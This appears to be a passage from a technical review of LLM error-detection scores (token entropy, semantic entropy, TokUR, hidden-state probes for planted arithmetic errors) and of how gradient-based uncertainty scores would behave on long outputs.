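Counting tokens detected errors about as well as semantic entropy, which needed ten sampled answers. The ordinary AUROC, which includes the effect of length, is still meaningful because length is a usable warning sign that takes little compute. Comparing answers of similar length shows whether a score adds anything to the token count. In that comparison, mean token entropy and semantic entropy did equally well, and only U-Lens clearly beat both. Its lead over the best other score ranged from 0.019 for Qwen to 0.047 for Magistral.

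TokUR measures how token probabilities change when small random perturbations alter the model's weights, which makes it the score in the table closest to a parameter gradient. It had the second-highest ordinary AUROC, but its AUROC fell by 0.094 when the answers compared were of similar length. Only the token count fell more, so much of what TokUR detected was apparently length. The perturbations are restricted to a low-rank form, so this result does not apply exactly to the isotropic score or to ParaGrad.

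### Errors that later steps take for granted

In multi-step reasoning, a wrong result can also have a high probability if it follows from an earlier mistake, because each token's probability depends on the text already written. Suppose a model calculates that 12 boxes of 5 pens hold 61 pens, and then that half of them is 30.5. Half of 61 is 30.5, so the model can give the second step a high probability even though the correct answer is 30.

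In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) studied this situation by building 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and inserting a wrong intermediate answer, such as one that was off by one or ten times too large. They tested Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, including one that could reason at length before each answer. They trained a linear classifier on each model's hidden states to tell whether the earlier text contained an inserted error.

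The classifiers had AUROCs above 0.98. None of the reported token scores had an AUROC above 0.70, and for the ordinary instruction-tuned models, maximum token entropy was at chance (0.500). For the reasoning model, one token score had an AUROC of only 0.308, because token uncertainty in its text was lower after an error than without one. The classifiers still worked when Goel and colleagues tested them on new problems and on kinds of error absent from the training data, so they had not simply memorised particular wrong numbers.

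However, the same classifiers were close to chance at predicting which planted errors would lead to a wrong final answer. A model may represent an inconsistency in the earlier text and then either correct it or carry it forward. The experiment therefore supports the view that hidden states contain information missing from token probabilities, but it does not provide a way to detect wrong answers. Planted errors may also be easier to recognise than a model's own, since the model would probably not have written many of them.

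### How gradient scores would behave on long outputs

LM-Polygraph and the comparisons by Chauhan and Braun and their colleagues include no score that uses the gradient of the answer's likelihood. Apart from TokUR, the most relevant evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, whose noise injection improved error detection more on GSM8K than on TriviaQA. Their method compares sampled answers, so it does not test how well a gradient's length detects errors. But the formulas suggest some problems that gradient scores would face.

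The isotropic score is the squared length of the average token gradient. Suppose each token's gradient has a part $c$ that all tokens share and a remainder of length $r$, and that the remainders are perpendicular to $c$ and to one another. Then for an answer of $T$ tokens

$$\lVert \bar g\rVert^2 = \lVert c\rVert^2 + \frac{r^2}{T}$$

With $\lVert c\rVert^2 = 0.1$ and $r^2 = 0.9$, the score is 1.0 for one token, 0.19 for ten and 0.103 for 300. If one doubtful token in the 300 had ten times the usual $r^2$, the score would rise by only 0.00009. In a long text the isotropic score would mostly measure the shared part, which might reflect the subject or the style, and a single false date would barely change it.

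ParaGrad and SemGrad add up the token gradients instead of averaging them, so their scores would partly measure length, as EDIS does. An answer four times as long would score about twice as high if its tokens' gradients were unrelated and four times as high if they pointed the same way. Dividing by the number of tokens would remove this effect but would dilute the influence of any single error.

The entropy weights in both scores also emphasise places where the model could have worded the answer differently. Suppose a solution has 20 such places, each with an entropy of 1.5 and a gradient of length 1, and one wrong number with an entropy of 0.3 and a gradient of length 0.4. If the gradients are perpendicular to each other, the 20 places together contribute 45 to the squared length of the weighted sum, and the wrong number contributes 0.014.

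Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, raise the same concern about scores that use every token, and average only the highest-scoring tokens. They tested this on question answering with a score computed from logits. Doing the same with gradients would require a separate backward pass for each token, and words that could easily have been phrased differently would still score higher than a wrong number the model was confident in.

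SemGrad has two further difficulties. It assumes that rewording a question should not change the answer, but rewording a sentence often should change its translation. Also, a late step in a solution may depend more on the numbers in the previous steps than on the question. If the model has written 61 pens, the probability of 30.5 may barely change with the hidden states that encode the original problem, so the semantic gradient would be small at that step even though the result is wrong.

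Computing gradients separately for each claim would reduce the dilution, because each sum would include only that claim's tokens, but it would require one backward pass per claim. At the speed Grünefeld and colleagues measured on short answers, 32 claims would take about 2 to 5 seconds, and longer texts would make each pass slower. CCP needs no backward pass, but it does need a second model to compare the alternative tokens.
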